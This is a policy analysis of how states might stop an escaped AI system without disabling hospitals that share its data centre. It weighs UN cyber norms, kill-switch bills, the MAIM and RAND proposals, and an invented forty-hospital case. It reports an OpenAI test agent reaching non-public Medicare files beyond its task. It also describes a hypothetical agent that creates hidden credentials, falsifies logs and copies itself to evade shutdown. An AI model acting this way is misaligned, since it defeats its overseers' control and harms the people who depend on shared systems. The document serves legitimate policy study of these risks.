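The United States and China announced their own communication channel on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن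 وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). An escaped AI system would fit that description more easily than it fits either UN norm. But the White House document named no agency to run the channel and listed no types of incident.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably to assign technical staff. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital.

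Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*,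 2026).

Even a working channel would begin as a way to send warnings. A shutdown would also require the state receiving the warning to be willing to act on it, and neither government has publicly promised to switch off a system at the other's request. A hospital in a third country would also depend on one of the two governments to pass on the warning.

### The Australian health portal

A 2026 incident gives some idea of how long notice can take when no procedure exists. In June, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and reached non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the dates below from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

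| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, reaches the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in their daily check |
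| 15 September | Staff confirm the problem, inform the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 pm and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports a gap of 84 days between the breach and the email, counted from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time. Services Australia then took more than five and a half days to take the portal offline.

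Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". The government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents. It also began a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

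OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and that OpenAI said it would welcome a requirement to report. The UN experts' rule on acknowledgements suits early, incomplete notices because the recipient can reply at once without accepting any of the content.

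Officials would surely move faster than these delays suggest if a foreign leader telephoned about an imminent attack. Nobody in this case was trying to stop a system that was still uncontained. Services Australia rated the impact "low", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". After the agency's executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline and agreed to do it, they did so the same day.

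Seniority would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. The UN procedure starts when an affected state detects an incident and notifies the host state, but Australia had detected nothing. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. In an AI emergency, the developer may well be the first to know, yet neither the territory norm nor the assistance norm gives it a role. Requiring developers to report to their own governments, which Triolo considers a precondition for the US–China channel, would fill part of that gap.

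Contacting the right people also took time, even once everyone knew who they were. On 17 September, the Signals Directorate helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, to be held five days later. A government that hopes to stop a system within hours would need the right contact details beforehand.

### When the host refuses, cannot act or does not answer

A refusal does not automatically violate the assistance norm. States should "respond" to "appropriate" requests, and a host has responded if it explains why it considers the evidence weak or the risk to its hospitals too great. A refusal is harder to defend under the territory norm, because after a good-faith notice the host can no longer say it did not know about the activity, although it can still dispute whether the activity is wrongful.

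The acting state can try to remove the reason for the refusal. If the host is worried about hospitals, another country could lend computing capacity for their records while the operator isolates the AI system. If the host doubts the evidence, a response team from a third country could examine it. The acting state can also approach the hosting company or the company's home government. But neither norm permits the acting state to break in after a refusal, so it would still need a separate legal ground, such as necessity.

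A host may agree that the system is dangerous but lack the people or equipment to stop it. In paragraph 30, the experts suggested that such a state consider asking other states or private companies for help. The acting state could offer its own engineers, who would then work with the host's consent. The experts also asked helpers to act in good faith. A host that still feared spying could choose engineers from a country it trusts more, or have the operator's staff type every command themselves.

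The hardest case to judge is a host state that does not reply. The experts set no deadline for acknowledging a request or deciding on it, and silence does not count as consent. The acting state should therefore try several routes at once, including the directory, its embassy, the national response teams and the data centre itself, and record each attempt in case it later has to plead necessity.

How long the requesting state should wait for a reply depends on when it expects the harm. Three hours without a reply mean little if the danger is a week away, but may be all the time there is if the system is already inside a power station's controls. The Australian email is a reason to wait when there is time. It sat unread for almost 36 hours, but the recipients acted on it once they had checked it. A government that took a similar silence for a refusal might break into a data centre whose operators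 would have helped.

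## Four ways to disable shared hosting, tested against the norms

American and British politicians proposed laws in 2026 that would let their governments order an AI shutdown at home. Researchers have also considered how one state might disable AI computers in another. The proposals differ in how much detail they include about the other people who depend on those computers.

### Mutual sabotage between rival states

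In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described the best-known version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if a state raced to build a dominant AI system, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of the system or lost it. Fear of sabotage would then deter states from racing.

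In Hendrycks and his co-authors' account, rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage. They could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, and finally to missile strikes, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. A cyberattack on a power plant would be hard to reconcile with Norm 13(f) even if no hospital used the data centre, because the UN experts listed power generation as an example of critical infrastructure.

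The paper suggests several ways to limit the harm to civilians. States could build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections so that rivals don't attack sites that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", and agree on joint off-switches. Building far from cities would protect residents from a missile aimed at a data centre, but it wouldn't help a distant hospital whose records are stored there. Inspections would help that hospital more if they showed who else used the building. The chapter on deterrence doesn't discuss hospitals or other tenants, perhaps because it is mainly about large AI projects rather than an escaped system on rented machines.

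Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, but they recommend that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack. They suggest measuring deterrence partly by the number of critical "zero-days", or software flaws unknown to the maker, that could disable a major project. A state that stockpiled such flaws would act against the spirit of Norm 13(j), which encourages states to report them.

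Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to tell how close a rival's project is to becoming dangerous. They could miss a real threat or attack because of a false alarm. An attack on shared hosting after a false alarm would deprive patients of care without making anyone safer.

### RAND's last resorts and the problem of cutting power

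Vermeer (2025) considered a more extreme emergency in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. He assumed that a rogue AI was spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat, and assessed three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers.

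Vermeer discusses the harm to civilians at length. The pulses could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike. An internet shutdown would disrupt industrial controls, finance and public safety, and without preparation it would significantly harm human well-being. AI tools would be less destructive, but they are speculative and might escape control. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan with partners before a crisis so they can respond locally and quickly.

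His paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when officials know where the system is. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined power cuts in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper on American law. They found that US officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough, and that a court order was the realistic route if private companies refused to act.

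Cutting grid power comes last on one proposed ladder of six responses because it is considered the least precise and the costliest. The first five are monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre's operator, and disconnection from the network. Cutting grid power may also fail, since in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

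### The American and British bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

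The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup. A company that received an order would have to notify users as far as practicable. These provisions would help a hospital that uses the AI system. They would do less for a hospital that only shares servers with it, because the orders go to AI companies, which may not know who else uses the servers.

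*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed in the UK Parliament by Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre. The risks that could justify an order included "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services", which a data centre shutdown could itself cause. Operators would have had to install secure communication channels and hold regular exercises. The High Court could have cancelled an order or awarded compensation, but the amendment included no specific protection for a data centre's other tenants. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June.

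Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs supported the plan, as did Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation. The government resisted Lord Clement-Jones's similar amendment in the House of Lords. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that this was partly because blocking access to models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on a national off switch, but it doesn't show that the switch would be useless against a dangerous system running in Britain.

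Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords' proposal. But in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he argued that dependence on foreign providers already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. His company would gain if customers left those providers, but the worry is reasonable. An American order to an American cloud company could affect servers in many countries, even though neither bill authorises a government to break into computers abroad.

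### An invented case with forty hospitals

This case and its numbers are invented. An AI system has escaped from a private developer and is running as one tenant in a *cloud region*, a group of data centres that one provider operates together. The region has three buildings, all in the host state. It serves 40 hospitals: 20 in the host state, 12 in a neighbouring state and 8 in a third state. The neighbour's national response team also keeps its email and case files there.

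The AI system runs only in Building A and has no copies elsewhere. Building A also holds the systems of 12 hospitals, four of them in the neighbouring state. The response team's systems are in Building B. The acting state is a fourth country with no hospitals in the region. It has found the AI system inside one of its power companies and expects a blackout within a day. The AI system has not yet harmed anyone, and no government directs it.

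For simplicity, suppose all three governments treat their hospitals as critical infrastructure, but the host state has not designated the cloud region itself. Suppose also that the acting state knows who the other tenants are, although in practice it often wouldn't. It does not ask the host state before the two measures it carries out itself, because it fears a leak.

| Question | Provider closes the tenant's account | Host state orders Building A powered down | Acting state disables the region remotely | Acting state has the region's network links cut |
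|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it state conduct and ICT activity? | Not state conduct if the provider decides for itself | State conduct; ICT activity if staff use software to switch off the machines | Both | State conduct; ICT activity if operators use remote commands, but probably not if agents cut cables |
| Does it damage or impair critical infrastructure? | No | Impairs 12 hospitals | Impairs 40 hospitals, and damages their systems if it erases storage | Impairs 40 hospitals |
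| Does the state intend or foresee this? | No harm to foresee | Foresees it | Foresees it | Foresees it |
| Is there a lawful ground? | Yes, the hosting contract | Probably, the host's authority over its territory | Probably not | Probably not |
| Does it harm a response team? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the acting state ask the host? | It need not, but should tell the host | Yes | No | No |
| Likely result | No violation | Probably no violation | Probably violates Norms 13(f) and 13(k) | Probably violates Norm 13(k); Norm 13(f) depends on the method |

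### Closing the tenant's account

The acting state can send the provider its evidence and let the company decide whether to shut down the hosting. No state would then have carried out the shutdown. If the provider's home government ordered the shutdown, the order would be state conduct, but Norm 13(f) would still not apply as long as no critical infrastructure lost service.

The main risk is that closing the account won't stop the system. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that creates extra credentials under its operator's normal billing arrangement, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It also gives the operator false logs. The provider would need to look for other accounts and compare the tenant's logs with its own records of power use and network traffic. Closing only the obvious account might alert the system without stopping it.

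The tenant may also provide something that hospitals use. If five of the 40 hospitals get their appointment software from the tenant's account, closing the account would impair their services, so the provider would have to move the software first or keep that part running. The American bill's provision on backups is meant for this kind of dependence.

### Powering down one building

The host state doesn't violate its own sovereignty by giving an order on its own territory, so this measure avoids the biggest legal obstacle to a foreign break-in. The host still needs authority under its own law. It would also be knowingly cutting off four hospitals in the neighbouring state, and whether that breaches an obligation to the neighbour is unsettled. If it doesn't, the order falls outside Norm 13(f), although the neighbour could fairly complain if nobody warned it.

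An order to the electricity company might leave the AI system running on backup power while hospital staff responded to a shutdown that hadn't happened. The order therefore has to reach the operator, who can turn off the generators as well. Working with the operator also gives the host a chance to move the 12 hospitals' systems to the other two buildings before the power goes off.

The response team keeps working because it is in Building B. The host would need to check that Building B doesn't depend on network or management equipment in Building A. If it does, a shutdown that seems local could disable the whole region.

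### Disabling the whole region remotely

The acting state doesn't want the hospitals to lose service, but it knows they will. On the damage-only reading, Norm 13(f) still covers the impairment, provided the operation is also unlawful.

Necessity is the acting state's most plausible excuse. There is real evidence of danger, because the AI system is already inside a power company's network and investigators can verify the break-in. But the state hasn't shown that disabling the region is the only way to prevent a blackout. The power company might disconnect its controls, the provider might close the account, or the host might act within the hour. Disabling the region would also cut off hospitals in three countries, which probably violates necessity's condition protecting other states' essential interests.

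A government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty might deny that Norm 13(f) applied, but it would still have to account for the harm to the neighbour's response team under Norm 13(k). The acting state knew it would leave the team without email or case files while 12 of the neighbour's hospitals were calling for help.

Asking the host first might make the break-in unnecessary, since the host could offer to power down Building A. If the host instead agreed to the remote operation, its consent wouldn't cover the other two countries.

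### Cutting the network links

Cutting the region's links leaves the machines on and the data intact, but hospitals outside the region can't open their records, so the effect on patients is much the same as switching everything off. The response team also loses its email. Sending agents to cut the cables by hand might avoid Norm 13(f), but not Norm 13(k) or the objection about sovereignty.

Isolation would protect the power company only if the acting state cut every link. Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking all network paths requires reaching many private companies, and that missing even one path is a problem. A private line that one hospital uses to reach its records might keep the AI system connected.

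The AI system would also keep running inside the region. Vermeer similarly thinks that shutting down the global internet could contain a rogue AI but not remove it. In the invented case, the system would be cut off from the power company but still be on the same provider's equipment as the hospitals' records. The hospitals' security staff could no longer connect from outside to check those records, and the provider's engineers would have to enter the building to remove the AI system.

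### Counting the harm to hospitals

A simple sum helps to compare the four measures:

*unprotected hospital-hours = hospitals affected × hours without service × share without a working fallback*

A *working fallback* is a backup system or paper procedure that lets the hospital keep treating patients safely. If a quarter of the hospitals have none, a 12-hour shutdown of the region causes 40 × 12 × 0.25 = 120 hospital-hours without a working fallback. Shutting down only Building A for the same time causes 12 × 12 × 0.25 = 36. Closing the account causes zero, assuming no hospital depends on the tenant.

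| Invented assumptions | Account closed | Building A powered down | Region disabled or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, a quarter without fallback | 0 | 36 | 120 |
| 72 hours, a quarter without fallback | 0 | 216 | 720 |
| 12 hours, every fallback fails | 0 | 144 | 480 |
| 72 hours, every fallback fails | 0 | 864 | 2,880 |

Extending the outage from 12 to 72 hours multiplies the harm by six. If every fallback fails, the harm rises fourfold, and if both happen, it rises 24-fold. Real outages at data centres have lasted from hours to weeks, so a government that plans for a 12-hour outage could badly underestimate the harm even if it assesses every tenant correctly.

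The three numbers in the calculation also affect one another. A hospital may manage on paper for a night but not for three days. If a quarter of the hospitals have no working fallback for the first 12 hours and half have none for the next 60, the total for the region is 120 + (40 × 60 × 0.5) = 1,320. That is 11 times the 12-hour figure, though the outage is only six times as long.

The method of shutdown can also disable hospitals' backups. Suppose that 16 of the 40 hospitals keep their backup in another building in the same region. Those backups keep working if only Building A is powered down, but disabling the whole region increases the number of hospitals with no fallback from ten to 26. A 12-hour outage then results in 26 × 12 = 312 unprotected hospital-hours, nearly nine times the figure for Building A, although the region serves only about three times as many hospitals.

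If the host delays the order long enough to give two of Building A's three unprotected hospitals a working backup, the total falls from 36 to 12. An intruder who wants to keep the operation secret can't give the hospitals that time.

The sum gives a trauma centre and a small clinic the same weight, counts no harm at hospitals with a fallback, and leaves out crowding at neighbouring hospitals, so it isn't an estimate of deaths. It also omits the danger from the AI system, so a government can't use it to decide whether to act. It is more useful for choosing between methods that would stop the system equally well.

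### If the AI system is attacking hospitals

Suppose the AI system has already disabled 60 hospitals elsewhere. Half of them have no working fallback, and officials expect the outage to last 72 hours if nobody stops the system. The same calculation gives 60 × 72 × 0.5 = 2,160 hospital-hours without a working fallback, compared with 312 for disabling the region for 12 hours along with its internal backups. The attack is now harming patients, so the acting state no longer needs a forecast to show that the danger is real.

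The host state would find it harder to refuse, because the assistance norm fits attacks on hospitals much better than an escape alone. Its officials could also call the affected hospitals and confirm the harm themselves.

These figures don't justify disabling the region if closing the account would stop the attack without harming the other tenants. They matter only once narrower measures have failed or would take too long. Even then, the strict reading of necessity would rule out seriously harming one country's hospitals to save more elsewhere. Disabling a response team would also be even more damaging during an attack on hospitals.

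The position would be different if the AI system were attacking the 40 hospitals that use the region. A shutdown would do little further harm to a hospital whose records were already unavailable, and all three governments might agree to it. The acting state should still ask each government, because some hospitals might be working normally and others might be about to recover.

Officials may also not know at first that an AI system is responsible. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Identifying the attacker was key to shaping the international response, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*. In the invented case, a government that blamed the host state too early might mistake a country that could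 help for the attacker.

### If the system has already copied itself

Once the AI system has copies elsewhere, disabling the region may harm patients without stopping the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes more generally that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many machines and have "no single plug to pull". Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the copies could be in smaller data centres that are harder to find. They think a shutdown is unlikely to work if a system can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

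Suppose there are six copies, each in a region like the one above, and each shutdown has a 90% chance of stopping the local copy. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of stopping all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Hospitals would go 6 × 120 = 720 hospital-hours unprotected even if a copy survived. The true odds could be much worse, because the system might make new copies while officials shut down the old ones.

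These odds greatly weaken the plea of necessity, unless stopping some copies would give defenders time. That is more plausible if the region holds most of the system's computing power, and much less plausible if the six copies are equally capable.

The case for a shutdown also depends on whether anyone can still regain control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". He argues that if it is impossible, governments need to invest immediately in resilience that restricts what the AI system can attack. In the invented case, that would mean giving priority to disconnecting the power company's controls and keeping hospitals running, not to disabling another region.

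Closing accounts is worth trying even if it might fail, because six closures would not harm the hospitals if none of them depends on the tenants. The providers would need to act at nearly the same time to give the system less chance to move. That would require evidence, contacts and agreed procedures in six places, which is a strong reason for the planning with partners that Vermeer recommends. Response teams in the host states could help find any remaining copies, but only if the shutdown had left their own systems working.

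## Whether states keep the norm, and whether it needs an emergency exception

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the new norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government blamed Russia. Governments have since accused each other of many more operations against critical infrastructure, and the accused have usually denied the accusations.

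A government planning an AI shutdown could learn from this record how much protection Norm 13(f) gives a hospital and what a state risks by violating it. The record is also relevant to whether states should add an exception for AI emergencies, because the same governments would invoke that exception.

### Five accusations since 2015

The table lists some of the best-documented accusations. Governments made them publicly, and none rests on a ruling by an international court.

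| Operation | Accused state | Did the accusers cite the norm? | What followed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Russia | Not in the American indictment, which relied on criminal law | EU sanctions and American charges against six Russian officers, both in 2020 | The Kremlin denied that its intelligence services carry out hacking attacks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Not in the White House statement | American sanctions in 2018; the 2020 measures also covered it | The Kremlin called the charge groundless |
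| Viasat's satellite network, 2022 | Russia | The EU cited UN members' shared expectations, but not Norm 13(f) specifically | Joint condemnation by the EU, Britain, the United States and others | Russia denies conducting such operations |
| Albania's online government services, 2022 | Iran | Yes, in a White House statement | Albania broke off diplomatic relations, and the United States imposed sanctions | Iran called the charge baseless |
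| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | China | Not in the main technical warning of February 2024 | Warnings to operators, and removal of malware from hundreds of routers in the United States | China called the story American disinformation |

The first attack on Ukraine's power grid is about as clear a case for applying the norm as there could be. Hackers took over computers at three electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, and staff needed up to six hours to restore power by hand. But Britain did not publicly blame Russian military intelligence until February 2020.

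NotPetya was malicious software that spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data around the world. According to the American indictment, Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. If the attackers meant to hit only Ukraine, Norm 13(f) protects Heritage Valley only if the word "intentionally" in the norm does not apply to impairment. The White House did not address that question when it called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". A state whose AI shutdown disabled a foreign hospital should expect a similar reaction, even if its lawyers think the norm covers only intentional impairment.

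In the Albanian case, the White House said Iran had disregarded the norm on critical infrastructure. It relied on Albania's own view that the affected networks were critical, and it did not mention that the norm covers only activity contrary to international law. This omission should worry a state that plans to defend its own operation as lawful. Days after Albania broke off relations with Iran, another attack hit its border-control system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

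Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies and their allies link to the Chinese state. The agencies said the group had hidden in American communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. While the hackers only wait, they do not damage or impair anything, so it is hard to call their conduct a breach of Norm 13(f), although some governments would consider it a violation of sovereignty.

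That case matters for AI emergencies because a state that wanted to be able to disable a foreign data centre within hours might need to break in long beforehand and keep its access secret. If the host state discovered the intrusion, it could not tell whether it was a precaution against runaway AI or preparation for war.

The table mostly lists accusations by Western governments and their partners, but other governments make similar ones. After a cyberattack disrupted petrol stations across Iran in October 2021, the head of the country's civil defence said he believed Israel and the United States were responsible, but that he could not yet prove it forensically. In July 2026, Iran complained at the UN about cyber operations that it said had accompanied American and Israeli military attacks.

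### An empty norm or a common standard

Some critics conclude from this record that the norms have had almost no effect. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a commentary from March 2026, argues that the gap between what states agree at the UN and what they do "has never been wider". Its main example is the territory norm. Criminals run large fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where officials tolerate or protect them. The commentary says these compounds have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020.

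The example is good evidence that states can ignore a norm without much consequence. But the commentary overstates the 2021 experts' report when it says they confirmed the territory norm as a binding obligation.

Governments have also been slow to do the preparatory work. In July 2025 Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the OEWG that there was a "huge gap" in implementing the norms on critical infrastructure. He said that half of UN member states had not designated their critical infrastructure sectors, according to a transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025* (2025). This makes Norm 13(f) harder to apply, because foreign governments have no list to consult. Many of these states may lack the staff to draw up a list, and the lack of one is not evidence that they attack other countries' infrastructure.

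Defenders of the norms value them as a shared basis for judging conduct. On 21 July 2026, at the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary, Colombia called them a "common language" that reduces uncertainty, and the Netherlands said they create mutual expectations although they are not binding. Both statements come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

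Ukraine used the norms this way in the same debate. Its delegate recited Norm 13(f) almost word for word, again without the condition about international law, and accused Russia of attacking energy, telecommunications and transport systems to make missile and drone strikes more damaging. Russia called the accusations "false and groundless" and said there was "no more brazen violator" of the UN framework than Ukraine. It accused Ukraine of sheltering hackers and fraudsters who target Russian civilians.

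Neither government claimed a right to attack the other's civilian infrastructure, and both used the UN framework to condemn such attacks. This somewhat supports the defenders' view. But a denial is easy to make, and a government might make one only to avoid sanctions. The sanctions and criminal charges in the table are also based on national or EU law, so governments could have taken these steps without the norms.

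Norm 13(f) has not stopped determined states from attacking infrastructure, but it has given their victims a standard that the attackers rarely reject in public. Nobody can count the operations that governments considered and abandoned, so the record can't show how much the norm deters attacks.

An AI shutdown could test the norm in a new way. The accused states in the table denied responsibility, but a state that identified itself to help hospitals recover would have to justify the shutdown. Other governments would then have to decide which reasons to accept.

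### The Global Mechanism's first plenary

At the July plenary, Pakistan asked for "clear international commitments" that critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, must stay "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict". Taken literally, that would be much stricter than Norm 13(f). Pakistan's wording has no condition about international law, doesn't mention intention, and makes no exception for emergencies. A state that knowingly disabled a hospital to stop an AI system would violate it, however great the danger.

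The International Committee of the Red Cross told the plenary that cyber operations in current armed conflicts "do not spare medical facilities". It also warned that technology companies often use the same infrastructure to serve armed forces and civilians, which exposes the civilians to attacks on the military customers. A hospital that shares servers with a dangerous AI system is similarly exposed to an operation against that system, although the Red Cross was speaking about war.

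According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia and several other countries want new, legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, want the rules to stay voluntary. Cuba told the plenary that the rising number of attacks proved voluntary norms were insufficient, and called for a treaty with permanent monitoring. Ukraine responded to such arguments by saying that the UN Charter is binding and Russia breaches it anyway.

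Ukraine's point is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would change behaviour by itself. A treaty could still add monitoring, which the norms lack. But Norm 13(f) covers only conduct that already breaches binding law, so making it a treaty rule would prohibit little that is lawful today unless states also removed that condition.

Waiting for a treaty also carries a risk. In March 2023 Russia and Iran said that accountability for peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure depended on a binding agreement, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025). The organisation, which campaigns for human rights online, fears that states could use years of negotiation to avoid accountability under existing law.

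States also disagreed about whether they need new norms. Israel, South Korea and the Pacific island states wanted to implement the existing eleven first. Tonga, whose national health system suffered a ransomware attack in 2025, said that drafting new language took time away from helping states apply the existing norms. China and Iran wanted additional norms. Brazil considered the two aims compatible, provided that states agreed by consensus.

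The Stimson Center reports that states were meant to adopt a checklist for implementing the norms in the OEWG's 2025 final report, but that they left it out, probably as part of a compromise about new norms. Many governments asked in July for work on the checklist to resume.

Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can exclude an applicant without giving a reason. Russia considers some of the groups politically biased, and European states blocked some Russian applicants in turn, according to Kommersant. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a personal stake, since the organisations they are affiliated with were among those blocked, but their figures are specific. Their concern is also reasonable, because diplomats need to hear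 from people who run these systems to understand how cutting power to a data centre would affect a hospital.

Those people may have a better chance of being heard in the Mechanism's two thematic groups. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary of the plenary, the first group deals with emerging threats and new technologies that affect critical infrastructure, and Australia and Egypt are leading its discussions. South Africa proposed, with Malawi's support, that this group discuss Norms 13(f), (g) and (h). The two groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026).

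No state discussed the risk of an AI system beyond human control in the norms debate on 21 July. Governments spoke about AI mainly as a tool for attackers. According to UNIDIR's summary, which is not exhaustive, states in the debate on threats also warned that AI finds software flaws, speeds up attacks and makes them easier for people with few resources. China came closest to raising the risk of losing control when it asked for new norms on AI's effects on cyber security and for some kind of barrier around the most advanced models, but it did not discuss how to stop a model that had escaped.

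Uncontrolled AI became a prominent subject at the UN two months later, but outside the Mechanism. On 23 September, leading AI researchers and executives addressed the Security Council. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* reports that two days later, a coalition of scientists, legislators and campaigners meeting alongside the General Assembly asked for both measures. The article does not mention the cyber norms.

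### The case for an exception

An emergency exception would be an extra sentence in the norms. It might say, to invent some wording, that Norm 13(f) does not apply when a state disables computers running an AI system that nobody controls and that threatens many lives. No government proposed or opposed such an exception in the July norms debate, and the published arguments concern new norms or AI incidents in general, so most of the arguments about the exception have to be inferred.

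The first inferred argument for an exception is that it would make the rules clearer. A government now has to work out whether its operation is lawful, what "intentionally" means and which tenants of a data centre count as critical infrastructure. An exception could replace some of that uncertainty with a list of conditions. Morocco supported the general idea in a published statement in July, saying the list of norms should not be "set in stone" because technologies such as AI change so quickly.

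An exception could also save time in an emergency if states had agreed beforehand on what evidence the acting state must show and whom it must warn.

The best inferred argument for an exception is that states could attach safeguards to it. They could limit it to governments that first asked the host state, chose the least harmful method, protected hospitals and emergency response teams, and accepted an independent review afterwards. A government that expects to break the norm in a catastrophe anyway would then have a reason to act more carefully.

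All three arguments have a basic difficulty. Norm 13(f) covers only unlawful operations, so a state acting lawfully needs no exception, and one acting unlawfully would get little from it because a voluntary norm can't change the state's legal obligations. The exception would amount to a promise by other governments not to call the operation irresponsible, which has some political value but wouldn't give the acting state a right to break in.

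### The case against an exception

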